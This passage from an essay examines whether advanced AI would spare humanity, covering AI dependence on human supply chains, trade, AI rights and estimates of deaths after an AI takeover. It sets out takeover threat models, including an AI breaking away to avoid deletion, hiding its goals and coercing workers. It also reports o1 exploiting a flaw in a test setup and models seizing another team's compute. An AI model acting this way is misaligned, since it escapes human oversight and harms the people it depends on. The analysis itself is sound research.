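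The need for a cool planet gives machines even less reason to keep people. Forests and plankton take up carbon dioxide with or without us, and Crist wrote that it was not at all clear why Gaia would need humans to control the climate. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that people contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism, but his cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence themselves. People are also the main cause of present warming, so a machine whose only goal was a cool planet would have a reason to stop us burning coal. It could do that by building us other power stations, but that goal alone would not make it choose that method.

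### Would machines be better off without oxygen and water?

Lovelock called oxygen a nuisance for cyborgs and thought the Earth had far too much water for them. Both help corrode metal, and salt from sea spray makes the corrosion worse. Damp also lets current leak between parts of a circuit, and heat shortens the life of many components.

Microsoft tested what happens when servers are protected from most of this. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team put 864 servers in a steel tube the size of a shipping container, filled it with dry nitrogen and sank it off the Orkney Islands, north of mainland Scotland. The tube lay 36 metres down for two years, and seawater carried away the heat. Microsoft raised it in the summer of 2020. The servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick* page.

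Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft* (2020) dates the announcement to 14 September of that year. TechRadar reported that eight of 855 servers had failed, while ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reported eight of 864. Either way, just under 1 per cent failed in two years, which implies a rate of about 7.5 per cent on land.

The engineers suspected two main causes, the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into the equipment. The experiment could not separate their effects because the capsule had both. Even if the nitrogen accounted for the whole difference, it would have prevented about 65 failures per 1,000 servers over two years. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a capsule every five years anyway.

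Microsoft has since ended the project. *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, saying that the project had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Working at sea is expensive, so her decision doesn't show whether using nitrogen would save money on land. Most data centres on land still run in ordinary air, which suggests that corrosion is not one of their operators' larger costs.

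If a machine did need to avoid oxygen, sealing it in a box would be very cheap. A 40-foot container holds roughly 20 kilograms of oxygen, while the atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes. Removing all the oxygen in the atmosphere by rusting iron would take about 1.5 million years of the world's steel production.

Eliminating plants would not quickly remove oxygen from the air. Powell writes that oxygen levels would plummet if machines eliminated most green plants, but the decay of all the dead plants and soil carbon would use up less than 1 per cent of the oxygen. Reactions with rock and volcanic gases would then take millions of years to remove the rest.

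Removing oxygen or the oceans would also deprive machines of things they use. The ozone layer forms from oxygen, so without oxygen, strong ultraviolet light would reach the ground and make plastics brittle, including the thin plastic solar sheets that Binder designed. Power stations that burn fuel would also stop. The sea corrodes equipment, but it is also the largest supply of cooling water on Earth, and Microsoft's capsule depended on it. Building inland to avoid salt would be far easier than removing the oceans.

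### How much would a colder planet save?

A sealed box can keep out oxygen and water, but the heat that computers produce has to go somewhere. A colder planet might therefore give machines something that no box could. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat. *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the Earth's present average of 288 K, the limit is 2.76 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 250 K, or −23 °C, it is 2.39 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Making the planet cold enough to freeze much of the ocean would save 13 per cent.

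Refrigerating the chips would not achieve the same saving. Moving heat from 250 K up to surroundings at 288 K takes extra energy equal to at least 38/250, or 15 per cent, of that heat. Adding 15 per cent to 2.39 gives 2.76 again, so even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as it saved.

The limit hardly matters for present computers. A typical AI chip of the early 2020s draws about 700 watts and does about a million billion simple operations a second. Each operation therefore takes around 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit. Even if every operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would be using 25,000 times the minimum. Better chip design could save far more energy than a colder planet. Colder air would also reduce the electricity needed for cooling, but the most efficient data centres already use less than a tenth of their electricity for that.

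Cooling the planet could reduce how much computing solar-powered machines can do. According to the energy-balance equation, cooling the Earth to 250 K would require cutting the sunlight it absorbs to (250/288)⁴, or 57 per cent, of the present amount. If the machines' solar panels lost the same share of light, they would supply 57 per cent as much energy, while each bit would take 87 per cent as much energy to process. The machines could then process only about 65 per cent as many bits as before. Spreading ice would account for part of the cut by reflecting sunlight, so the panels would lose less light, but snow and ice would also cover many of the places where panels could go.

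Removing carbon dioxide would cool the planet without dimming the sun. In a 2010 simulation, the climate scientist Andrew Lacis and colleagues removed carbon dioxide and the other long-lived greenhouse gases. Within 50 years the average temperature fell to about −21 °C, because the colder air lost most of its water vapour too. In reality the sea would release more carbon dioxide as machines removed it from the air, so they would have to remove much more than the air held at the start. This might still be worthwhile for an enormous machine economy whose computers had come close to Landauer's limit, but the cooling would end nearly all farming.

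Such machines could save more energy by moving to Antarctica. The average temperature at Vostok, a Russian research station high on the ice, is about −55 °C, which would lower Landauer's limit by 24 per cent, nearly twice the saving from freezing the rest of the world. However, Antarctica could hold only so many machines before their heat began to warm it.

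## Are AI systems' needs met inside human infrastructure?

AI systems that moved to Antarctica or froze the planet to save energy would have to run the kinds of mines, factories and power stations that people run now. Some writers conclude that AI systems have more reason to keep people alive than to endanger them, because an AI that killed the people who supply its chips and electricity would soon stop working.

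### What stands behind one answer

When someone asks a chatbot a question, chips in a data centre produce the answer in seconds without anyone's help. Most of the human work happens beforehand. Technicians at the data centre replace failed servers, cables and pumps. Crews inspect power lines and repair them after storms. A replacement for a burnt-out large transformer can take two years or more to arrive. Operators run many solar farms and dams remotely, but a typical American nuclear power station employs 500 to 800 people.

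The chips depend on far more people. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how companies make them. Production can take over a thousand steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Designers send their plans to a manufacturer, often TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. Three other companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside each AI chip.

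The chip supply chain starts at mines. Chip makers need silicon crystals, which their suppliers grow in crucibles of very pure quartz, and much of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024, and crews had to repair roads, railways and power lines before shipments could return to normal.

Nobody has counted all the people AI systems depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR guesses that today's systems need tens of millions of people. That would be less than 1 per cent of humanity, but those people in turn need farmers, doctors and teachers.

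### How soon would the machines stop?

Thousands of chips work on one calculation when a large AI model is trained, so a single failure can halt the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained one family of models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78 per cent of them. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

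Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. They expected a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. Restarting everything took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 per cent of the time for training. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups that could fail and recover separately.

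Software can replace a faulty server with a spare, but it cannot repair the faulty one, and it misses some faults. In the job on 32,000 chips, seven machines that made calculation errors caused 37 interruptions, and engineers took several hours to several days to trace each cause.

Many interruptions to AI training leave no hardware broken. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming training on the same hardware, cites reports in which a restart alone fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 chips. An IBM figure cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026) is a better guide to how fast a data centre would run down. IBM saw 2 to 5 per cent of its AI hardware fail each month, and many of the failures needed repair by the supplier.

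If a fraction *f* of the servers fails each month and nobody repairs any of them, the share still working after *t* months is

(1 − *f*)^*t*.

If 2 per cent of the remaining servers failed each month, half would be gone after nearly three years. At 5 per cent, it would take just over a year. These estimates treat every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic, but they also leave out shared equipment such as cooling pumps, whose failure could stop a whole hall of servers at once.

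Electricity would fail much sooner. Backup generators usually have fuel for a day or two. Coal power stations keep weeks of fuel on site, gas power stations depend on pipelines that people operate, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when they lose grid power. Most grids would probably fail within days or weeks because nobody would be there to restart generators that had shut down.

A few AI systems could last longer. A server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, which a solar farm the size of four tennis courts could supply on average, with batteries for the night. An AI that had prepared a setup like this might run for years after everyone had died. It would slowly run down, though, unless it also had robots that could scavenge parts and build things from them.

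### Would an AI protect the people it depends on?

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like ours would probably doom itself too. It would lose the power grid, and its chips would wear out in about five to seven years. Reading every manual would not be enough to replace them, because much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and engineers pass it on by working alongside apprentices.

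People can keep AI running only if they are fed and healthy and live in a society that works. An AI that ruined the human habitat would therefore lose the support it needs to pursue its goals. People usually cite instrumental convergence as a reason to expect conflict, but here it gives an AI a reason to protect people. For example, Omohundro's chess robot needs electricity to play, so as long as people run the power stations, it needs those people to be fed.

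An article in Live Science raises the question of why a superintelligence would get rid of humans when they are such willing servants. People already spend their working lives building server farms, expanding power supplies and mining rare earths, and they are putting AI systems in control of weapons.

Being useful to an AI would be a poor guarantee of good treatment. An AI that reasoned only from its needs would have a reason to keep chip engineers and the people who support them alive, but it could force people to work or let a region without relevant industry starve. The argument counts against human extinction and the collapse of the whole biosphere, but much less against lasting oppression or the loss of part of the habitat.

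Dependence would also limit the damage from machines that do not plan, such as those in Landry's account of selection. If automated mines poisoned the rivers and the workers who repaired the mining equipment died, the mines would break down and stop expanding. The same would happen to Critch's automated companies if they still needed human workers when farmland ran short. But this limit would take effect only after many people had died, and the carbon dioxide or lead the machines released would remain.

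### What would machines have to take over?

The protection lasts only while AI systems need people. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself after every human had died. She lists the requirements in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, then mine quartz, make chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as solar storms.

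Machines already do part of the work at every stage:

| Part of the chain | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Share work among servers and remove faulty ones | Replace parts, mend cooling systems, trace unusual faults |
| Power stations and grid | Routine control; many solar farms and dams run unattended | Refuel, overhaul equipment, rebuild lines, restart after blackouts |
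| Chip factories | Carry silicon wafers between machines and process them | Service the machines, adjust settings, solve new problems |
| Chip-making machines | Print and inspect circuits | Build, install and repair the machines |
| Mines | Drive trucks at some large sites | Most work at smaller sites, and repairs nearly everywhere |
| Robots | Some assembly | Most assembly and nearly all repairs |

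A labour dispute at Samsung gave a rough measure of how far chip factories can run without their staff. On one night in April 2026, many workers skipped an eight-hour shift after a protest over pay. *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026) reported union figures that put the fall in output that night at 18 per cent for memory and 58 per cent for the processors Samsung makes for other companies. The union had an interest in reporting a large drop, and some staff were still at work. Even so, the memory lines kept most of their output for one night with far fewer people than usual.

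A long absence of workers would be a harder test. Fortune (2026) reported in May that nearly 45,000 Samsung workers planned to strike for 18 days. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung began feeding fewer wafers into its lines several days before the planned date. An analyst it quoted estimated that the lines would need another two to three weeks to restart and settle after an 18-day stoppage. Workers whom AI companies cannot do without can also bargain for a share of the profits. Samsung's rival SK Hynix had already agreed to give its workers 10 per cent of its yearly operating profit.

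Samsung and SK Hynix both want to run their factories with fewer people. Samsung plans to make all its factories "AI-driven" by 2030, with robots that operate production lines, move materials and assemble products (Samsung, 2026). SK Hynix plans to build an autonomous chip factory by the same year (Hornbeck, 2026, *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030*). These plans cover the companies' own buildings, and a chip factory with no staff would still depend on the suppliers of its machines, chemicals and power.

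Cotra and Lee disagree about when the whole chain could run by itself. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He doubts that robot makers are close to matching the human hand, with its many touch sensors, or the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use in a remote mine. He also points to a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have its robots.

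Cotra replies that humanoid robots need better minds more than better bodies, and that AI is improving fast. She says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, their total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. That is within Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when a good prototype will exist, and whether some other technology could make such robots unnecessary. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might instead design tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves.

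Lee and Cotra also disagree about the skills that no manual records. Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects AI companies to train systems on exactly these skills, because chip supply is holding the companies back and automation would be profitable. Her answer is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of suppliers behind them, where automating each odd job would bring less profit. She expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

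AI systems may stop needing human expertise well before they stop needing human physical labor. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, and Lee agrees that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks an AI would still need tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site at each mine and wherever a cable under a floor needs fixing. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, alongside millions of robots. The difference matters for safety because an AI could bribe or coerce a few thousand people far more easily than tens of millions.

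In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring progress by how much an industry's output would fall if all the people left. Today it would fall by 100 per cent in every major industry. An industry reaches what Cotra calls *adequacy* when machines alone can first produce anything. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow progress in the industry more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. AI production would have to get past adequacy before an AI could survive human extinction for long, but people would be in danger earlier if an AI could control the workers it still needed.

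### When would an AI have reason to break away?

An AI that depends on people can be switched off by them, so dependence can give it a reason to become independent. Let *a* be the chance that people will stop it if it stays dependent, and *b* the chance that it will fail to keep itself running if it breaks away. Suppose that it gives no weight to people and would achieve equally much either way if it survived. It then gains from breaking away only if

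*b* < *a*.

At present *b* is close to 1, so this reason rarely applies. Automation lowers *b*, and companies are automating for profit, whatever AI systems want. An AI could therefore become able to run without people while only doing its job. It would have less reason to break away if its owners let it pursue its goals, because *a* would then be small.

An AI's dependence on human infrastructure protects people less if the AI expects to be shut down soon than if it can wait. If an AI believed that people were 90 per cent likely to delete it next week, it would be more likely to survive by breaking away, even with an 80 per cent chance of breaking down afterwards. It would not need a working chip factory at first, because existing chips would last a year or more. It would also need far less electricity than people use now. Dams alone generate about nine times as much as all data centres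 consume, though something would have to keep the dams and power lines working.

AI Impacts argues that a careful AI would want to test its skills before relying on them, and that people would notice the tests. An AI might find it easier to hide its real goals in conversation than to hide a chip factory, but it would not have to hide a factory that people had asked it to run. One commenter complained that AI Impacts had missed ways around the obstacles because it had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view. He agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for some time, and thought it worth finding out how long.

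Not every AI would have a reason to break away from human infrastructure. A system that only wants to finish today's task has little use for an independent power supply, though AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seize resources. A system that values people enough would refuse to harm them even if it could manage without them. And an AI that did want independence would not necessarily want to destroy the human habitat, because it could build its own power stations and leave ours running.

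### Who is fighting over data centres?

People already argue fiercely about the resources data centres use, mostly over local supplies. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to energy regulator figures cited by Marciniak. Contracts already signed could raise it to 31 per cent by 2034. New Irish data centres must now provide enough generation or storage to match the power they request. In west London, where data centres have contributed to a shortage of grid capacity, developers of some new homes were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

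In 2026, the Danish government proposed ending its first-come, first-served rule for grid connections. Hospitals, defence and households with heat pumps or electric cars could then go ahead of large data centres. Ministers and officials would openly decide which needs come first.

The effect of data centres on household electricity bills is unclear. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and a 2024 study for its legislature found that they were paying the full cost of their service. It also estimated that growing demand could add 14 to 37 dollars a month, after inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040, because the state would need so many new power stations and lines. Ohio regulators approved a tariff in 2025 that makes data centres pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they never use it, so that other customers don't pay for abandoned projects.

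Disputes over pollution and water follow a similar pattern. In Georgia, the owner of a coal power station had expected to close it in 2035 but may now run it until 2038, partly because of demand from data centres. In Chile, a court ruled in 2024 that Google's plan for a data centre in Santiago had to account for the effect of climate change on local groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said it would propose an air-cooled one, which would cool the servers without the water that residents wanted to protect.

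American opposition to new data centres grew quickly in 2026. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause them, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). In September, Baltimore County in Maryland extended its pause by a year (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

State governments have been more hesitant. In April, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (Governing, 2026) described a proposal in Maine to pause projects above 20 megawatts, the average demand of about 16,000 American homes. In June, New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits, which would become the first statewide pause if the governor signed it (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). By December, New York had a moratorium, but lawmakers thought it too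 weak, and a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

The parties to these disputes are all people or their institutions. Residents and environmental groups face technology companies, investors and electricity suppliers, and governments are on both sides. In Washington state in December, the governor backed tighter rules while environmental justice groups demanded a halt to construction (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). The public is split too. In a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre near their home.

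An aluminium smelter that needed as much power and water as a data centre would cause many of the same disputes, so the disputes alone are not evidence that AI systems have turned against people. They do show that machine needs and human needs can compete for the same river or power line, even when no AI is pursuing anything. They also show that people whose income depends on meeting the machines' needs can be powerful advocates for them. For now, a county council can still refuse permission, and the company then has to look elsewhere.

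### Does the push to expand come from the economy?

If companies and investors are driving the demand for more data centres, the cause of the expansion may be economic. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developers cannot expect AI to serve human well-being while they build it in an economy that does not. Companies compete for profit and speed, and an advanced AI built in such an economy might learn to pursue endless growth and treat people as one more resource. By their count, humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, and AI with goals of its own played no part in this.

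O'Neill and colleagues are post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop pursuing a larger economy and aim instead for enough for everyone within environmental limits. They argue that more efficient machines would not be sufficient, because companies use the savings to produce more. If AI answers become cheaper, for example, people can end up asking for so many more that total electricity use rises. They propose fixed caps on resources, such as a limit on data centres' energy use or a "compute budget". They would also put AI companies under collective ownership and give them a social purpose instead of a profit motive.

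In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) trace AI's environmental risks to similar causes, namely concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and secrecy about how the systems work. They reviewed existing research and interviewed six experts, so their framework helps identify causes but doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

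The economic explanation fits the present well. Boards approve data centres because they expect customers to pay, and construction slows when those expectations fall. After the internet boom of the 1990s, American telecommunications companies cut their investment from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, by Marciniak's figures, although fibre-optic networks needed electricity and equipment just as much after the crash as before it.

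It is a weaker account of what future AI systems would want. Developers train models to predict text and to do tasks that people approve of, and none gives a model the goal of economic growth. A system could also seek more compute without that goal. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, some models took another team's resources to finish a single job. A cooperative or a government laboratory could build a model that did the same.

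O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to *satisfice*, meaning to reach a sufficient level of something and then stop, instead of maximising it. They would set minimum levels for meeting human needs and upper limits on pollution and resource use. A system that truly accepted those upper limits could not damage the planet by endlessly checking its results, unlike Bostrom's, which kept recounting its 32 paperclips. Getting an AI to accept the limits is the ordinary alignment problem, and changing who owns the company would not solve it.

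If one country stopped pursuing growth, data centres might move to another, and governments in an arms race would have reasons to build them even if nobody made a profit. A cap on electricity use would need wide agreement to work. But nobody would need to know whether the demand came from shareholders, generals or an AI, as long as people still controlled the power supply.

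## Could trade, law or resources in space leave room for humans?

While people control the power supply, they can decide how much power machines get. They could lose that control, and machines could become able to mine, build and repair everything they need without human help. Even then, people might keep a habitat if the machines gained from trading with them, if a shared legal system protected human property, or if energy in space were so plentiful that the machines would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth.

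### What comparative advantage guarantees

The case for trade comes from comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them does everything better, because each still has to choose how to spend its time. Suppose a machine and a person can do the following in a day:

| | Reports written | or bridges inspected | Reports given up for each inspection |
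|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But if it pays the person one report per bridge inspection, a person who inspects five bridges in a day gets five reports instead of the one they could have written. The machine pays five reports for inspections that would have taken it as long as writing ten. Any price between 0.2 and 2 reports per inspection leaves both better off.

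Yudkowsky works through a similar example, with hot dogs and buns, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it keeps anyone alive. When cars arrived, horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Europe now has about 90 per cent fewer horses than in 1890. The principle also did not protect Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to European settlers than trade with them.

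In the example, the machine gains from trade because its time is limited. If anyone can build another machine, nobody will pay a person more for an inspection than the extra machine would charge. Let *h* be the work a person does in a day at the job where people compare best with machines, and *a* the work a machine does at the same job. Let *c* be the power the machine uses and *s* the power needed to keep a person alive. If power is the only cost, the person can live on wages only if

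*h*/*a* ≥ *s*/*c*.

For bridge inspection, *h*/*a* is one tenth, so if the machine runs on 1 kilowatt, the person can earn at most the value of 100 watts. Growing a person's food under lamps takes 5 to 10 kilowatts, according to the earlier estimate for the whole world, so the wage would buy only 1 to 2 per cent of the power needed. The cost of building the machine would raise the wage somewhat, but better factories would reduce that cost and lower the wage again.

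Ordinary farming would not help if machines could bid for the land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Today's solar farms would supply 20 kilowatts from that area, enough to run 20 such machines. Together, the machines could inspect 1,000 bridges a day, while a person fed from the same land could inspect five.

Some work would keep its value because customers want a human to do it, as with live music or sport. Most of those customers would probably be human, so the work would bring in little income from the machines. People who owned land or shares in the machine economy would be much safer. Landowners could live well on the same high rents that would ruin tenants, without doing any work of value to the machines, as long as the machines respected their ownership.

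### Would AI systems respect human property?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether the machines share a legal system with them. AI systems that traded, lent and invested would need ways to settle disputes and protect property. If they seized people's property, other owners might fear losing theirs too. Hanson compares people living alongside such systems to today's pensioners. Younger people could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but the law that protects those savings also protects everyone else's.

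Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. In the illustrative numbers below, the first number in each pair is the result for people and the second is the result for AI systems.

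| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If AI systems don't attack, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If AI systems attack, people get 1 by attacking back and 0 otherwise. AI systems face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over certain harms, as corporations can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small trades over a long time. A side that cheated on one trade would gain little and could lose all later trades. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they say such rights already make conflict less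 likely among companies and among states.

Suppose trade with people is worth *v* a year to the AI systems and should continue for *T* years, while an attack would bring a single gain *g*. They do better by keeping the peace if

*v* × *T* > *g*.

This supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal while AI systems need human workers, because *v* is then large. Once machines can do the work themselves, *v* shrinks to the benefit they still get from human labour, which could be less than the value of the land people live on. Stronger AI systems would also risk less by attacking. The proposal therefore seems most useful early on, and later protection would depend more on AI systems needing rules among themselves, as Hanson argues.

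Those rules could leave people out. Taking human property would frighten other owners only if they thought the same could happen to them, and people are easy to tell apart from machines. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court held that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, while settlers' titles stayed secure. Nine years later the court sided with the Cherokee against the state of Georgia, but soldiers still drove most Cherokee off their land in 1838. For generations, slave owners enforced contracts with one another under laws that treated enslaved people as property.

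Excluding people would be harder if people and AI systems owned the same companies, since cancelling the human shares could cast doubt on the AI systems' shares too. Excluding them would be easier if human property were recorded separately or lay in places that only people used.

Even secure ownership would not be enough to protect the human habitat, because a farmer can keep a field and still lose the harvest to heat or pollution from elsewhere. The law would have to stop the polluters. If it only made them pay for lost crops, a rich machine economy could pay and still ruin the climate, and the money would be little use to people who had nowhere left to grow food.

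### Hanson's cities

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world that people share with digital minds. These "ems" are software copies of particular human brains, and a typical one thinks about 1,000 times faster than a person. Most ems live in a few tall, hot cities, filled roughly half with computer hardware and half with pipes for cooling and transport. Iced water flows in, and hot air rises into clouds above the city. Biological people live far away, mostly retired comfortably on their investments.

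Ems that worked together might want to live close to one another, even if land elsewhere was cheap, because distance delays messages. A message sent 100 kilometres and back takes at least 0.7 milliseconds, which would feel like 0.7 seconds to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human mind.

Their power supply would be harder to confine. A city using 1 terawatt from today's solar farms would need about 100,000 square kilometres of land for them, roughly the area of Iceland. Nuclear or fusion power would take much less land, but its waste heat would spread beyond the city. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. If its energy use began at today's human total and doubled at the same rate, in about ten months it would produce enough waste heat to warm the planet by 10 K. Rapid gains in efficiency might delay this.

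Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by the ordinary calendar, so his scenario gives little idea of how people would fare over a century. Ems would also start out with human memories and habits, including whatever respect for the law the copied people had, while AI systems built in other ways might not.

### A 77-dollar share of the sun

If machines could expand into space, they would have far more energy than is available on Earth. The Earth, with radius *r* = 6,370 km and distance *d* = 150 million km from the sun, catches a fraction *r*²/(4*d*²) of the sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Some people who want AI development to speed up conclude that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth and would leave it alone.

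Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that the abundance of resources in space would not lead a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. He imagines one that surrounds the sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by 4.5 ten-billionths. The same share of the 170 billion dollars owned by Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate, is about 77 dollars. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger that amount, but this gives him no reason to do so. Yudkowsky compares offering human labour in exchange for the sunlight to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for 77 dollars. Arnault would buy it only if he valued it that much and couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere.

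Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence would want every bit of light. His example of the persistence that MIRI expects is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. In a computer-security exercise, the program o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the answer. Yudkowsky adds that a company whose AI was satisfied with one solar panel would build a more ambitious one, and that a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort.

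The o1 episode shows persistence at an assigned task, which is different from wanting unlimited energy. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the much more capable GPT-5.5 never took a forbidden shortcut, even when avoiding it left a job unfinished. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that some superintelligences want all the light.

Yudkowsky is right that plentiful energy gives no protection by itself. Protection depends on whether the AI wants to spare people, and he grants that Arnault could spend 77 dollars on anything he liked. People would also be asking to keep sunlight they already have, and someone who would never give a stranger 77 dollars might still hesitate to take a stranger's last 77 dollars.

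### How much would sparing people cost?

Christiano had estimated that killing people would raise an AI's total resources by at most one part in a billion. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the main drawback of sparing people would be a delay to industrial expansion, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year.

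A delay can cost so little because the universe is old and large. As it expands, distant galaxies move out of reach over a period of roughly 10 billion years, so a month's wait would lose about one part in 100 billion of them. That calculation suits a patient system with no rivals. For other systems, the same month could be much more expensive:

| Kind of AI system | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
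| Patient, without rivals, wants distant galaxies | About 1 part in 100 billion |
| Values each year's results 10 per cent less than the last | About 0.8 per cent |
| Has a rival whose industry doubles every year | Industry 6 per cent smaller than the rival's |
| Has a rival whose industry doubles every month | Industry half the size of the rival's |

Greenblatt says slight concern might not save people if the AI is impatient or there is a race. He also says an AI might care slightly but never act on it, just as people often neglect very small priorities.

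He estimates an 85 per cent chance that misaligned AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive would protect people from industrial expansion. He raises this a little because the AI systems might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand fast. Violence during the takeover and AI systems that want to kill people add to the risk. Overall he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

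The small motive to spare people might come from training or from the hope of a reward. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive, or suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers are testing how it treats the weak. If sparing people took a billionth of its resources and passing the test would gain it a millionth, it would spare them as long as it thought the chance of such a test was above one in a thousand. But it would also have to consider simulators who rewarded the opposite, and Greenblatt is unsure what an AI would conclude from this reasoning.

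One reader put the chance that an AI that had taken over would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and attributed most of that chance to dealings with aliens. He argued that training good enough to give an AI real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a serious objection to Greenblatt's estimate of 85 per cent. But training might partly succeed, leaving an AI with some concern for people and a stronger wish for power.

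Another reply, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, questions the arithmetic. A billionth of everything an AI could ever reach might be an entire galaxy of 100 billion stars, and an AI that cared slightly about people might care more about the galaxy.

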